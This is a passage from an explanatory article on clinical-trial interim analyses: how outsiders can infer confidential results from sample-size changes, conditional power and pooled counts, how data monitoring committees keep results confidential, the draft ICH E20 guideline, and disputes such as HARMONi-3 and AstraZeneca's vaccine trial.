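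The model shows which reactions would matter, but not how common they are. Ventz and colleagues call for data that link each release of results to the enrolment and dropout decisions that follow it.

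## What outsiders can infer when no results are published

Doctors and investors can sometimes work out unreleased interim results without anyone breaching confidentiality. After an interim analysis, a trial's managers may recruit more patients or carry on as before, and people who know the rule behind that decision can use it to infer what the data showed. They can also infer results from totals that combine the treatment groups, if one group's results are predictable.

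### A change in sample size

A sponsor usually sets the size of a trial with a formula. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, the number of patients in each group is

n = 2(zα + zβ)²σ² / δ².

Here δ is the between-group difference the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much patients vary. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, zα is 1.96, and for 90% power zβ is 1.28. If a sponsor expects a drug to lower blood pressure by 4 points more than placebo, and σ is 10, the trial needs 132 patients per group.

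Suppose the sponsor is unsure about the 4 points and plans to recalculate halfway, after 66 patients per group, using the difference seen so far. The sponsor then announces that the trial will grow to 234 per group. Anyone who knows the rule can turn the formula round:

δ = σ(zα + zβ)√(2/n) = 10 × 3.24 × √(2/234) = 3.00.

Only an interim difference between 2.997 and 3.003 gives a sample size of 234 per group, so the outsider knows the committee's estimate to two decimal places. With 66 patients per group, the standard error is 1.74, so the z-value is 1.72 and the p-value is 0.085.

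The estimate is much less precise than those decimals suggest, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.4. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, a review article, criticises this kind of recalculation because it treats an estimate from a limited number of patients as the true value. The same step lets outsiders work backwards through the formula to the estimate.

Other adaptations have the same weakness, including response-adaptive randomisation, which assigns more new patients to whichever treatment has done better so far. The ICH draft on adaptive designs warns that someone who knows the procedure and sees the current assignment ratio can learn about the interim effect.

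### A funder asks for one number

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a government funder, once had to decide whether to keep paying for a trial that added warfarin to aspirin in patients with diseased arteries in the limbs. Fleming and colleagues report that it asked for the conditional power, a figure that looks less sensitive than a treatment effect. Conditional power is the probability that a trial will end with a positive result given the data so far, and here it was to be calculated on the assumption that the true effect equalled the effect observed to date.

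Under that assumption, conditional power is the interim result in different units. If a fraction t of the data is in and the interim z-value is z, then

conditional power = Φ{(z/√t − 1.96) / √(1 − t)}.

The funder would know t, so it could solve for z from the conditional power. Halfway through a trial, a conditional power of 20% means that z is 0.97, and 80% means that z is 1.81. Calculating conditional power from the originally planned effect would not hide z, since the answer would still depend on z in a known way.

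The DMC refused, with the support of the steering committee's chair and the principal investigator. Those two then asked experienced trialists whether a sponsor should receive such data on request, and more than two dozen replied, all saying it should not. The survey is weaker evidence than its unanimity suggests, because the people who ran it had already taken a side and their question described a committee of reputable experts who were monitoring the trial carefully. The funder was reasonably concerned that money spent on a hopeless trial would not be available for other research. A DMC can address that concern by calculating conditional power itself and recommending that the trial stop if the figure is very low.

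### The promising zone

Many sponsors use conditional power to decide whether to enlarge a trial. Under the "promising zone" rule, which the statisticians Cyrus Mehta and Stuart Pocock popularised in 2011, the trial grows only if conditional power is intermediate, meaning the result is encouraging but the trial might narrowly fail for lack of patients. It keeps its planned size if conditional power is already high, or so low that extra patients would probably be wasted.

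An outsider who hears that a trial's sample size has not changed can't tell whether the interim result was poor or very good. An increase is far more informative because it places the result within a narrow range.

Ansun Biopharma (2026) announced such an increase on 1 June for its trial of DAS181, an inhaled drug for parainfluenza pneumonia, in patients with weak immune systems who needed oxygen. The DMC had reviewed the data at about 75% of the planned 72 patients. According to Ansun, the committee recommended a larger sample and noted that the results were in the promising zone defined in the protocol. The company described the study as still blinded, which was true in the sense that each patient's treatment assignment remained concealed.

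The announcement did not give the zone's limits. If they were 50% and 90% conditional power, which is plausible, the interim z-value was between 1.70 and 2.25 by the formula above. Readers could therefore infer that the drug was ahead of placebo by roughly two standard errors, with a two-sided p-value between 0.02 and 0.09.

The new sample size would narrow this further. The table assumes that the committee reviewed the interim results after 54 patients and chose a total sample size that would restore conditional power to 90%. The calculation uses a standard test that gives each stage of the trial the weight planned at the start.

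| Interim z-value | Conditional power with 72 patients | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 55% | 138 |
| 2.00 | 76% | 95 |
| 2.20 | 88% | 76 |

A smaller increase in target enrolment means a better interim result. Ansun left the new target out of its announcement, but sponsors normally list a trial's target in a public registry.

Even in a blinded trial, such news can make doctors more eager to enrol patients, or less willing to let a very sick patient risk getting placebo. No antiviral is approved for this pneumonia, so hopes for DAS181 were probably high already.

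### HARMONi-3 and the meaning of "continue as planned"

People can also learn something from a decision to change nothing, if they know that a change was possible. HARMONi-3 compared ivonescimab, a new antibody drug, with pembrolizumab (Keytruda), the established drug, in patients with advanced lung cancer. Both groups also received chemotherapy. One of the trial's main endpoints was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. The trial analysed patients with squamous tumours, one of the main types of lung cancer, separately.

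In February 2026 Summit Therapeutics, the sponsor, announced that it would add an early interim analysis of progression-free survival in the squamous group. A positive result would have let the company approach regulators months sooner. On 30 April, Summit Therapeutics (2026) reported that the DMC alone had reviewed the data and recommended that the study "continue as planned". It added that the interim analysis had faced a "meaningfully higher bar" than the final one would, because it used only a minimal share of the permitted false-positive rate.

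The statement contained no efficacy figure, but investors already knew what success would have looked like. Summit's shares closed nearly 26% lower the next day, at $16.12, according to BioSpace's *Summit shares descend as PD-1/VEGF asset misses early survival mark*.

Analysts then tried to infer the result. Fierce Biotech reported that Citi's analysts estimated the threshold at a p-value of about 0.001. They suspected that too few patients had progressed or died by the time of the analysis, though they could not rule out a weak effect. Leerink Partners compared the trial with HARMONi-6, an earlier trial in China in which ivonescimab had reduced the risk of progression or death by 40%. Its base case was an effect about 10 percentage points smaller in HARMONi-3, with considerable uncertainty.

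On 30 November, Summit Therapeutics announced that the final analysis of progression-free survival had succeeded. Among 603 patients the hazard ratio was 0.70, a 30% reduction in risk, as Leerink's base case had implied. Median progression-free survival was 10.4 months on ivonescimab and 6.4 months on pembrolizumab. Overall survival showed only a favourable trend.

A rough calculation shows how the same drug could miss in April and succeed in November. Summit's April statement gave neither the number of events nor the exact threshold, so the calculation assumes 300 events and a two-sided threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to a z-value of 3.29. The standard error of the log hazard ratio is 2/√300, or 0.115, so success required an observed hazard ratio below exp(−3.29 × 0.115), or about 0.68. A drug whose true hazard ratio is 0.70 would miss more often than not. Citi suspected that there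 were fewer events, and the last column shows the chance of a miss in that case. With 200 events, the observed ratio would have had to be below 0.63.

| True hazard ratio | Chance of a miss with 300 events | Chance of a miss with 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 78% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 96% |
| 1.00 (no difference) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 300 events, the miss was real evidence against the most optimistic view. An investor who had thought hazard ratios of 0.60 and 0.80 equally likely should now have favoured 0.80 by about seven to one. With 200 events, those odds fall to less than three to one. But the miss was almost useless for telling a modest benefit from none, since a trial would nearly always miss in either case. How much investors should have learned therefore depended on the number of events, which they did not know.

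The benchmark was uncertain too. ESMO Daily Reporter's *First-line ivonescimab plus chemotherapy improves progression-free survival in squamous NSCLC* (2025) gives HARMONi-6 a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.78, which includes 0.70. That trial had also met its endpoint at an interim analysis, so the selection effect described in the first section probably inflated its estimate somewhat. The true benefit may have been the same in both trials.

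Share prices don't reliably show whether the market overreacted in April. Summit's stock opened 70% higher on the November news, at $18.06. But two weeks earlier, according to BioSpace's *Summit shares rise 70% as ivonescimab beats Keytruda in lung cancer survival*, the FDA had rejected ivonescimab for another type of lung cancer, so the price had fallen for reasons unrelated to HARMONi-3.

There is no sign that the April news changed how doctors ran the trial. The trial was double-blind, and the group still recruiting was the one with non-squamous tumours. But doctors recruiting for that group were offering patients the same drug that newspapers had just described as disappointing. Summit could have prevented the inference only by not telling investors about the extra analysis, and then a success would have surprised them.

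### Pooled figures

Pooled data conceal the comparison between treatments only if nobody knows what to expect in the control group. With two groups of equal size, the pooled rate is the average of the two rates, so

treated rate = 2 × pooled rate − control rate.

In the stroke trial from the first section, 180 of 2,000 patients have a stroke, a pooled rate of 9%. If earlier trials suggest that 10% of similar patients on placebo have a stroke, the rate on the drug must be about 8%. An outsider who knew the true placebo risk could estimate the benefit as precisely from the pooled count as the DMC could from the unblinded data.

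In practice the control rate is a guess, and any error in it is doubled in the estimated benefit, which is twice the gap between the assumed control rate and the pooled rate. If the trial recruited healthier patients than expected, with a risk of 9% in both groups rather than the assumed 10%, a useless drug would appear to prevent 2 strokes per 100 patients.

Outsiders can infer the drug group's rate from a pooled count most reliably when the control rate is close to zero. Suppose a side effect almost never occurs without the drug, and doctors record 12 cases in a trial with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. Nearly all 12 cases must be in the drug group, a rate of about 12%. If the pooled count is zero, no assumption about the control rate is needed, because both groups must have had zero cases. A company that announces "no cases so far" in a blinded trial has therefore published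 the unblinded result for that side effect. Zero cases among 75 patients on the drug is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4%, so the result may be weak evidence of safety, but it can reassure doctors enough that they check for the side effect less carefully.

Inferring results takes a few more steps in trials that measure survival. *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* (Nguyen, Posch and colleagues, 2026) examines platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group. When the test of one treatment ends, its results usually include the median survival of the controls, while another treatment may still be under test against many of the same controls. Staff also track the number of deaths in both groups combined for the unfinished comparison, because that number determines when its final analysis takes place.

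Suppose a trial has followed 100 controls and 100 patients on the experimental treatment for 10 months each, and the published median survival for controls is 5 months. If the death rate is constant, half of the controls die in the first 5 months and half of the survivors in the next 5, which makes 75 deaths. If the pooled count is 135 deaths, about 60 were in the treatment group, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.66.

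Staff can sometimes work out which group a death occurred in from pooled counts alone. If they see a separate count for each of two treatments combined with the controls they share, a death that raises only one count must have occurred on that treatment, and a death that raises both must have been among the controls. Staff who see the counts change one death at a time could sort many of the deaths by group.

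Nguyen and colleagues then simulated the worst case, in which a sponsor uses such information to analyse a treatment early if it looks good and wait if it does not. Every kind of leak they tested raised the false-positive rate. The increase was largest when the sponsor knew the actual hazard ratio as well as the number of deaths, and it grew when the second treatment joined the platform later.

The best strategy for a sponsor with full knowledge amounts to an unplanned extra look at the data. One extra look halfway through the trial would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 8.3%, according to the figures in the first section. A statistician could correct for the look if the sponsor admitted to it, but the sponsor could claim that outside events had prompted the early analysis, and nobody could easily disprove that. The simulation measures how much damage such a sponsor could do, but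 it is not evidence that any sponsor has done it.

### How much a decision gives away

Some decisions reveal much more than others, and statisticians can measure the difference. *The Cost of Sequential Adaptation and the Lower Bound* (2022) considers a trial that can choose among several sample sizes at an interim analysis. The paper uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity such as a treatment effect. The information in the interim data splits into a part carried by the choice and a part that remains once the choice is known. An outsider who knows the rule for choosing the sample size, but sees only the choice, has the first part.

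For a yes-or-no decision the share is easy to calculate. If the true effect lies d standard errors from the threshold, the decision carries

φ(d)² / {Φ(d) × [1 − Φ(d)]}

of the information in the interim estimate.

| What outsiders see | Share of the interim information |
|---|---|
| A sample size that matches exactly one interim estimate | 100% |
| One of three sample sizes, at most | 81% |
| Yes or no, true effect at the threshold | 64% |
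| Yes or no, true effect 1 standard error away | 44% |
| Yes or no, true effect 2 standard errors away | 13% |
| Yes or no, true effect 3 standard errors away | 1.5% |

A yes-or-no decision is most informative when both outcomes were about equally likely. Under the assumptions above, a true hazard ratio of 0.70 in HARMONi-3 would have been only 0.2 standard errors from the threshold, so the miss was nearly as informative as such a decision can be.

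The O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundary, which requires very strong evidence at early looks, therefore has a second advantage. In a trial with 90% power and five looks, the decision at the first look carries only about 1% of the information, because almost any drug would fail to cross the boundary that early. The decision at the fourth look, taken by itself, carries about 55%. Announcing that the trial will continue is therefore nearly harmless early on but can reveal a lot later.

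*An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions* (Caruso, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the estimated effect shifts when an analyst who has the data takes the interim decisions into account. In one example, a trial stops for success after 12 patients because the average response is 1.0, just above a threshold of 0.85. An analyst who ignores the stopping rule would take the most likely true effect to be about 1.0. Allowing for the rule lowers that estimate by roughly half. The rule makes little difference when the observed average is far above the threshold.

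They also compare stopping boundaries in a planned antidepressant trial. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries distorted the final estimate less when the true effect was small, and Pocock boundaries, which stay the same at every look, distorted it less when the effect was large. The metric has no natural scale, so it can be used to rank designs but not to show that a distortion is acceptable. It also measures the effect on the final analysis, which is related to, but different from, what outsiders can learn from a decision.

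### Remedies and what they cost

ICH recommends several ways to make interim results harder to infer. One is to allow only a few possible sample sizes, so that many different results lead to the same change. In the blood pressure trial, the rule might be to recruit 234 per group if the interim difference is between 2.5 and 3.5 points, and otherwise to stay at 132. People who learn that the sample size has risen to 234 would then know only that the difference was in that range.

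The coarse rule can make the trial the wrong size. An interim difference of 3.4 requires 182 patients per group, so recruiting 234 per group adds 104 more people than necessary across both groups. A difference of 2.5 requires 337 per group, and with 234 the power is 77% instead of 90%. The rule also hides little from outsiders. The range extends only half a point either side of 3, while the chance error in the estimate is 1.74 points, so they still know nearly everything useful about the interim result. If the range were wide enough to hide the result, the trial would hardly adapt to its data.

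Another remedy is to keep the rule secret. The sponsor can describe it in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, open only to designated staff who have no part in running the trial. Outsiders then see the new sample size but can't reliably work back from it to the interim results. They can still guess the rule, as Citi's analysts guessed the threshold in HARMONi-3, because most sponsors choose from a small set of standard methods. Secrecy also prevents patients, doctors and other researchers from checking during the trial whether the sponsor is following its plan.

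Sponsors can instead hide the new sample size, for example by telling each hospital only that recruitment has not finished or by giving each hospital its own target. This is hard to keep up because consent forms must remain accurate and someone has to order enough of the drug. It also achieves little if the company announces the increase to investors, as Ansun did.

The most effective protection is to recalculate the sample size without looking at the treatment effect. In blinded re-estimation, a statistician uses pooled data to update the standard deviation and keeps the target difference fixed. If the standard deviation in the blood pressure trial turns out to be 12 instead of 10, the sample rises from 132 to 190 per group, and outsiders learn only that patients vary more than expected.

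A treatment effect slightly increases the spread of the pooled data, but not enough to detect. With two equal groups, the pooled variance is σ² + δ²/4, so a 4-point effect raises it from 100 to 104. After 132 patients in total, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 13, more than three times the increase.

*Statistical analysis plan for continuous positive airway pressure plus mandibular advancement therapy* sets out a cautious approach for PAPMAT, a trial of combined treatments for sleep apnoea. An independent statistician recalculates the sample size after at least 29 patients have finished, without assessing whether the treatment works. The new total must be between 64 and 90. If it is 64 or 90, outsiders cannot work out even the exact variability.

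*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* adds that blinded methods generally have little effect on the false-positive rate, whereas unblinded recalculation can double it unless the researchers plan for it. But blinded re-estimation can't correct for a sponsor's overestimate of the drug's effect, which is often the reason for wanting a larger sample. It is also less private when the endpoint is an event such as a stroke, because the new sample size then depends on the pooled event rate. An outsider who recovers that rate can combine it with a known control rate, as described above.

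Because no method is certain to work, ICH also asks sponsors to compare the results from before and after an adaptation. In the blood pressure trial, these are the results from the first 66 patients per group and the next 168. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the drug's apparent effect would have to change by about 4 points, as much as the effect the sponsor originally hoped to find, to stand out clearly from chance.

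## Who may see interim results, and what they may say

Modern trials restrict the interim comparison between treatment groups to a data monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports, because anyone who knows the figures could act on them or accidentally reveal them. Everyone else works from pooled data and the committee's recommendation, which may be one sentence long. This only works if certain people are kept apart, and each separation can fail.

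### Where the committees came from

In 1967 an advisory group under the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg recommended that large trials funded by the US National Heart Institute have outside experts review the accumulating data. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in more than 8,000 men who had survived a heart attack, was among the first to do this. One of its drugs, clofibrate, looked better than placebo by the usual significance test at several points in the first two and a half years. The committee let the trial continue, and after five years 20.0% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of those on placebo.

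Government funders adopted data monitoring committees (DMCs) first, and drug companies mostly followed in the 1990s. US regulations still require a DMC only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. For all other trials, the FDA issues guidance, which binds neither the sponsor nor the agency.

### From the data cut to the closed session

Suppose the committee for the stroke trial meets in June. The trial's managers choose a cutoff date for the data, called the data cut, perhaps the end of March. Events after that date don't count towards the June report. Hospitals then send in missing records, and a panel of neurologists who don't know the treatment assignments decides which suspected strokes were real. This makes the figures more complete and accurate, but it also means they are older when the committee sees them. In ACTG 019, the delay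 was about three months.

The sponsor's statisticians usually write the analysis programs, since they know the trial best, and test them on made-up treatment codes. A separate statistical group, ideally from another organisation, then replaces the made-up codes with the real ones and runs the programs, so that the sponsor's staff don't see the results.

This barrier fails if the data show who is taking the drug. If the stroke drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points in most patients, an employee who checks incoming records for errors can guess many of the assignments and then look up who had a stroke. Sponsors can ask a central laboratory to withhold revealing blood tests, but a doctor's blood pressure reading is harder to hide. Even when the barrier works, statisticians who have no other part in the trial may not notice that a strange result comes from a badly designed form, and they cannot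 freely ask the people who would know.

The group prepares two reports. The open report pools the treatment groups and covers recruitment, missing records, dropouts and other matters that managers need to discuss. The sponsor and the lead investigators attend the open session, where the committee can question them. They then leave, and the committee reviews strokes, deaths and side effects by treatment group in a closed session, with only the reporting statistician present. Some committees finish with a session for members alone.

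Closed sessions prevent the sponsor from seeing the comparison, but the sponsor can still notice how the committee behaves. If members ask for every liver test since January after a closed session, the sponsor will suspect liver damage. A careful committee sends such requests through the reporting statistician or asks for several kinds of data at once. An unscheduled meeting is also a signal, and the committee can't disguise it completely.

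Some trials label the groups A and B, so that even the committee does not know which one is taking the drug. The FDA's 2006 guidance discourages this, because a committee must weigh harms against benefits and the two call for different amounts of evidence. Most people would need less evidence to stop a trial because a new drug causes strokes than because it prevents them. The committee of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial might have looked again sooner if it had known that the group with most of the early events was the one on the drugs. Coded labels also offer little secrecy, since a familiar side effect in the first table can reveal which group is taking the drug. ICH counts data labelled A and B as unblinded in its rules on who may see them.

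Before the first meeting, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter, which sets out who may attend each session, what the reports contain, the stopping boundaries and how the committee makes recommendations. In 2005 a British research group called DAMOCLES published a template that many trials have followed. Without a charter, a sponsor who hears that the committee is worried might ask to see "just the safety data", and members would have to decide on the spot whether to refuse. However, a charter cannot cover every situation, and the sponsor usually drafts it.

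### The recommendation and what follows from it

The committee can recommend that the trial continue unchanged, change, pause or stop. ICH wants the recommendation to go to designated people at the sponsor who are separate from the trial team. It also wants sponsors to plan adaptations that they can carry out without seeing any unblinded results. If the committee picks a new sample size, for example, the sponsor needs only the number. But as the previous section showed, people can infer a good deal about the interim results from that number, so ICH also favours coarse rules.

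A recommendation to stop is different, because the sponsor can hardly decide whether to accept it without seeing results. ICH therefore allows the committee to share the key efficacy and safety results. This leaves the trial less protected if the sponsor rejects the recommendation, because it then continues the trial knowing those results. The damage is smaller if the few people who saw them take no further part in the trial, but they will often be the company's most senior managers, who control its budget.

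The committee does not control the press release about its recommendation. The sponsor writes it and may describe an ordinary "continue" as encouraging. A committee can reduce this risk by stating only its recommendation in its letter. According to Ansun, its committee added a remark about the promising zone, which Ansun then published.

### The rules in force and in draft

The FDA's March 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, is still in force in the United States. It sets out the arrangement described above, including open and closed sessions. It also advises that a statistician from outside the sponsor prepare the unblinded reports, especially in trials meant to give definitive evidence of a drug's effectiveness. If the sponsor uses its own statistician, that person should take no part in managing the trial.

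In February 2024 the FDA published *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, a draft to replace its 2006 guidance. The draft keeps the main principles and covers practices that were uncommon in 2006, such as adaptive designs and committees that monitor several trials of the same drug.

ICH's draft guideline E20 is stricter about access in adaptive trials. It "strongly" recommends that only the committee and the independent statistical group see unblinded results, and that the statistical group neither include committee members nor support other parts of the trial. The people with access should have no conflicts of interest and no role in trial activities. The same limits apply to open-label trials, where doctors know what their own patients are taking but don't need to see the totals for the whole trial.

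The ICH Assembly met in Prague on 17–18 November 2026 and appears not to have adopted E20. *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports the adoption of Q1, a guideline on how drugs keep in storage. GMP Publishing's news page, *ICH*, names only Q1 among the decisions. E20 did not seem close to adoption in the summer either. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), the Swiss regulator's account of the June assembly, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, lists three efficacy guidelines that had made good progress by then, and E20 is not among them. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final version of E20.

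### What the industry objects to

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 comments on E20. Most of the groups welcomed a common standard, and their main complaint was paperwork. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and industry statisticians thought it would take far more effort to justify an adaptive design than a fixed one. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European drug industry federation, EFPIA, argues that a trial without interim analyses should sometimes need justification too. Such a trial may run for years before anyone learns that it should have stopped early for futility (little chance of success).

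The point about futility is fair, and the extra paperwork seems hard to justify for a plain stopping boundary, whose properties statisticians have understood since the 1970s. The point is weaker for designs that change several features at once, where more people may need more information.

EFPIA also objects to the committee's discretion under E20. E20 asks sponsors to describe an "anticipated" rule for each adaptation, and prefers statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from it, for example because the better dose turns out to have an unexpected side effect. EFPIA replies that this leaves it unclear whether the sponsor has really specified the design in advance, and that methods valid under any departure may be so conservative that the adaptive design loses its advantage.

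How much efficiency the trial loses depends on the adaptation. If a trial is supposed to stop halfway when the drug is doing no better than placebo, binding the committee to that rule would prevent some false positives, and the sponsor could slightly lower the critical value at the end. With a one-sided error of 2.5%, the chance that a useless drug is behind halfway and still passes 1.96 at the end is 0.025²/2, or 0.03%. Preventing those false positives would let the sponsor lower the critical value from 1.960 to about 1.955. Leaving the committee free to ignore the rule therefore loses almost no efficiency.

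Changing the sample size costs more. In the blood pressure trial from the previous section, the sponsor planned two stages of 66 patients per group and then enlarged the second to 168. A test that stays valid whatever the committee decides gives each stage the weight it had in the original plan, here one half of the variance each, so a patient in the first stage counts about 1.6 times as much as one in the second. The expected z-value is proportional to

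√½ × √66 + √½ × √168 = 14.9,

compared with √234 = 15.3 if all patients counted equally. Squaring 14.9 gives 222, so the trial has the power of one with 222 patients per group instead of 234. A loss of 5% is real but modest, and most sponsors would probably accept it in return for a committee that can use its judgement.

Two of the smaller comments bear more directly on confidentiality. INCiPiT, an Italian network for trials in children, suggested that sponsors give interim results to the agencies that assess whether a treatment is worth paying for. That would help the agencies plan, but it would also reveal the results to a group that negotiates prices with the sponsor. Breakthrough T1D, a charity for type 1 diabetes, pointed out that trials of cell therapies often have a single group and no blinding. The pooled data are then the result, so there is no comparison between groups to hide.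 Restricting access to the totals still helps, but every doctor who treats several patients has already seen some of the results.

### When the sponsor needs to know

Sponsors sometimes have good reasons to want interim results. A company may have to decide two years before the trial ends whether to build a factory. In another common case, a trial begins with two doses and a placebo, and drops one dose after an interim analysis.

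A committee can often choose the dose by following a rule, without involving the sponsor. Suppose the higher dose lowers blood pressure by an average of 4 points and the lower dose by 3, with a standard deviation of 10. A committee that simply keeps the dose with the better average will choose the higher one 62% of the time after 20 patients per group, and 72% of the time after 66. These odds are poor enough that the committee should also consider other factors, including side effects, the doses used in earlier trials and whether patients can tolerate the drug for years. The sponsor usually knows more about these than the committee does.

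ICH nevertheless treats access for the sponsor as an exception that needs a compelling reason, written down at the planning stage. As few people as possible should have access, and none of them should be involved in running the trial. If each person who knows the results has a 1% chance of letting something slip, the chance of a leak is about 8% with eight people and 25% with 28. The sponsor should also keep a detailed record of who saw which data, which regulators can use to investigate a leak.

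For planning decisions such as the factory, the FDA's 2006 guidance suggests that sponsors put their questions in writing and word them to reveal as little as possible, ideally with a yes-or-no answer. The wording affects how much even a yes-or-no answer reveals. Halfway through a trial, a sponsor could ask whether conditional power is above 50%. A yes would mean that the interim z-value is above 1.39. If the drug works as well as planned in a trial with 90% power, the answer carries 47% of the information in the interim estimate, by the formula in the previous section. Asking whether conditional power is above 10% lowers this to 25%, because the answer is more predictable, but that answer is also less useful for deciding about a factory.

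The choice of dose also reveals some information, mainly about how the doses compare with each other. Doctors who hear that the trial has dropped the lower dose can infer that the higher one probably looked better or safer, but they learn much less about whether either dose beats placebo.

### What a check at the end can find

Because these barriers can fail unnoticed, ICH also wants sponsors and regulators to look for signs of bias after the trial ends. They should compare results from before and after each adaptation, consider who had access to which information, and look for changes in how the trial ran, including the kind of patients who enrolled. Sponsors should discuss with regulators in advance whether each stage will be large enough for the before-and-after comparison.

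Comparing a trial's results from before and after an interim analysis usually won't detect the effect of a leak. In a trial with 90% power, the planned effect is 3.24 times the standard error of the final estimate. If the interim analysis falls halfway, the difference between the effects measured in the two halves has twice the standard error of the final estimate. Suppose the first half shows the planned effect, but a leak then changes doctors' behaviour so much that the measured effect in the second half falls to 50% of it. The difference is then 1.62 final standard errors, or 0.81 of its own standard error, and a test at the usual 5% level will detect it about 13% of the time.

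The reverse mistake is possible too, since selection alone can make later results look worse than early ones, as in the molnupiravir trial.

Comparing patients' characteristics before and after an interim analysis is a more sensitive check than comparing their outcomes. If a trial enrols 1,000 people before the analysis and 1,000 after, and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, a shift of one year in the average age is 2.2 standard errors and would probably stand out. But the average age can also shift because a new hospital joined, so the check can show that the trial changed at about the time of the analysis, but not that somebody had heard the results.

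### Legal duties to disclose

In the United States, two kinds of legal duty sometimes require people to disclose information that a trial would otherwise keep confidential. The first is the duty to participants. Where appropriate, consent forms must promise that researchers will tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to stay in the study. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court held that researchers can owe a legal duty of care to the people they study. The institute had compared ways of reducing lead paint in houses where families with young children lived, and parents alleged that it had been slow to tell them about high levels of lead dust.

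A participant in a drug trial could make a similar argument about an unfavourable interim trend. The comparison is imperfect, because a dust measurement describes a known hazard in one family's house, whereas an early difference between two groups is often due to chance. A trial can use its stopping boundary as a principled definition of a significant finding, provided the consent form explains that interim results will otherwise stay confidential. Some ethicists think participants should be able to see the figures anyway.

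The other pressure comes from investors. US securities law punishes false statements and half-truths about matters a reasonable investor would consider important, but it does not generally punish silence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court said that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, and in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) it held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main rule against securities fraud. A sponsor can therefore keep quiet about an interim analysis, but calling the trial promising while knowing of bad results would be a half-truth.

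The sponsor cannot defend itself by saying that the bad results were not statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), which concerned reports that users of a cold remedy had lost their sense of smell, the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test of what investors need to know. A committee may follow its stopping boundary and ignore an early excess of strokes, but a court could still find that investors would have wanted to know about it.

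These cases give sponsors a self-interested reason to stay blind. A company that doesn't know its interim results cannot mislead anyone about them, and its managers can sell shares or raise money without trading on inside knowledge. Once a few executives have seen the data in order to choose a dose, the company has to be careful in every statement it makes about the drug, and may have to keep those executives from trading. European Union law adds to this burden by requiring listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible unless they meet the conditions for a delay.

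So the law does more to support the barrier between committee and sponsor than to threaten it. What the company says about the committee's recommendation is a greater problem. Summit, for example, could hardly have stayed silent after the early analysis of HARMONi-3, because investors would have taken silence as a sign of failure.

### Regulators who watch in real time

The FDA's real-time trial programme, which began in April 2026 with two early-phase trials, lets the agency's reviewers see signals from a trial as they arise. The appeal is speed, because a sponsor ordinarily completes a trial, cleans and analyses the data, and writes a long submission before reviewers see any data.

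Starting with early-phase trials limits the risk. These trials are small and often have no blinded control group, and the sponsor usually watches the results patient by patient to set the next dose. Letting the FDA see the results too adds little to what people already know. Early-phase trials also rarely provide the final proof that a drug works, so a distorted result may still be corrected later.

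The same arrangement would be harder to justify in a large blinded trial. Reviewers advise sponsors on protocol changes while a trial is running. If they have seen the treatment comparison, their advice can reveal it, just as a DMC's questions can. For example, if a reviewer suddenly starts asking about heart rhythm, the sponsor might infer that the treatment affects it. The reviewers would also have many more looks at the data than a committee that meets twice a year, so they would need a boundary designed for continuous monitoring.

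The FDA could deal with much of this by separating the staff who watch a trial from those who advise its sponsor and judge the final application. It recommends the same kind of barrier to companies. The separation would also lose some of the speed, because the people who decide on approval would again start from the finished data.

### The AstraZeneca dispute

A data monitoring committee normally speaks only to the sponsor, which puts it in a difficult position if it thinks the sponsor has misled the public. One committee faced this problem in March 2021, in the US trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The trial had more than 32,000 participants, two thirds of them in the vaccine group. On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine had reduced symptomatic disease by 79%, based on 141 cases up to 17 February.

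The monitoring board, which had seen newer data, wrote the same day to the company and to two US government bodies involved in the trial, including NIAID, the institute that had set up the board. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained the letter, the newer data put efficacy between 69% and 74%. Shortly after midnight, NIAID said in a statement that the board was concerned about outdated information, which "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data". AstraZeneca replied that its figures came from a planned interim analysis and promised the latest results within 48 hours.

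| Published | Cases | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2021 | 141 | 79% |
| 25 March 2021 | 190 | 76% |
| September 2021, final report of the primary analysis | 203 | 74% |

The 49 cases added between the two March announcements show why the board objected. The published percentages imply that about 42 of the first 141 cases, and about 62 of all 190, were in the vaccine group. About 20 of the new cases were therefore among the vaccinated and 29 on placebo. Because twice as many people received the vaccine, this is an efficacy of about 65%. The margin of error runs from 39% to 80%, so the newer cases do not prove that protection was lower than AstraZeneca had first announced, but they show that the company published its first figure when a less flattering one was nearly ready.

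Whether a public rebuke was the right response is debatable. The 95% confidence interval around the 76% figure ran from 68% to 82%, and every number in the dispute lay inside it. The vaccine clearly worked, and an official statement that something was wrong with its data may have discouraged some people from taking it. But the board had reason to think the company would not have corrected the figure so quickly on its own, and doctors and regulators around the world were about to use that figure.

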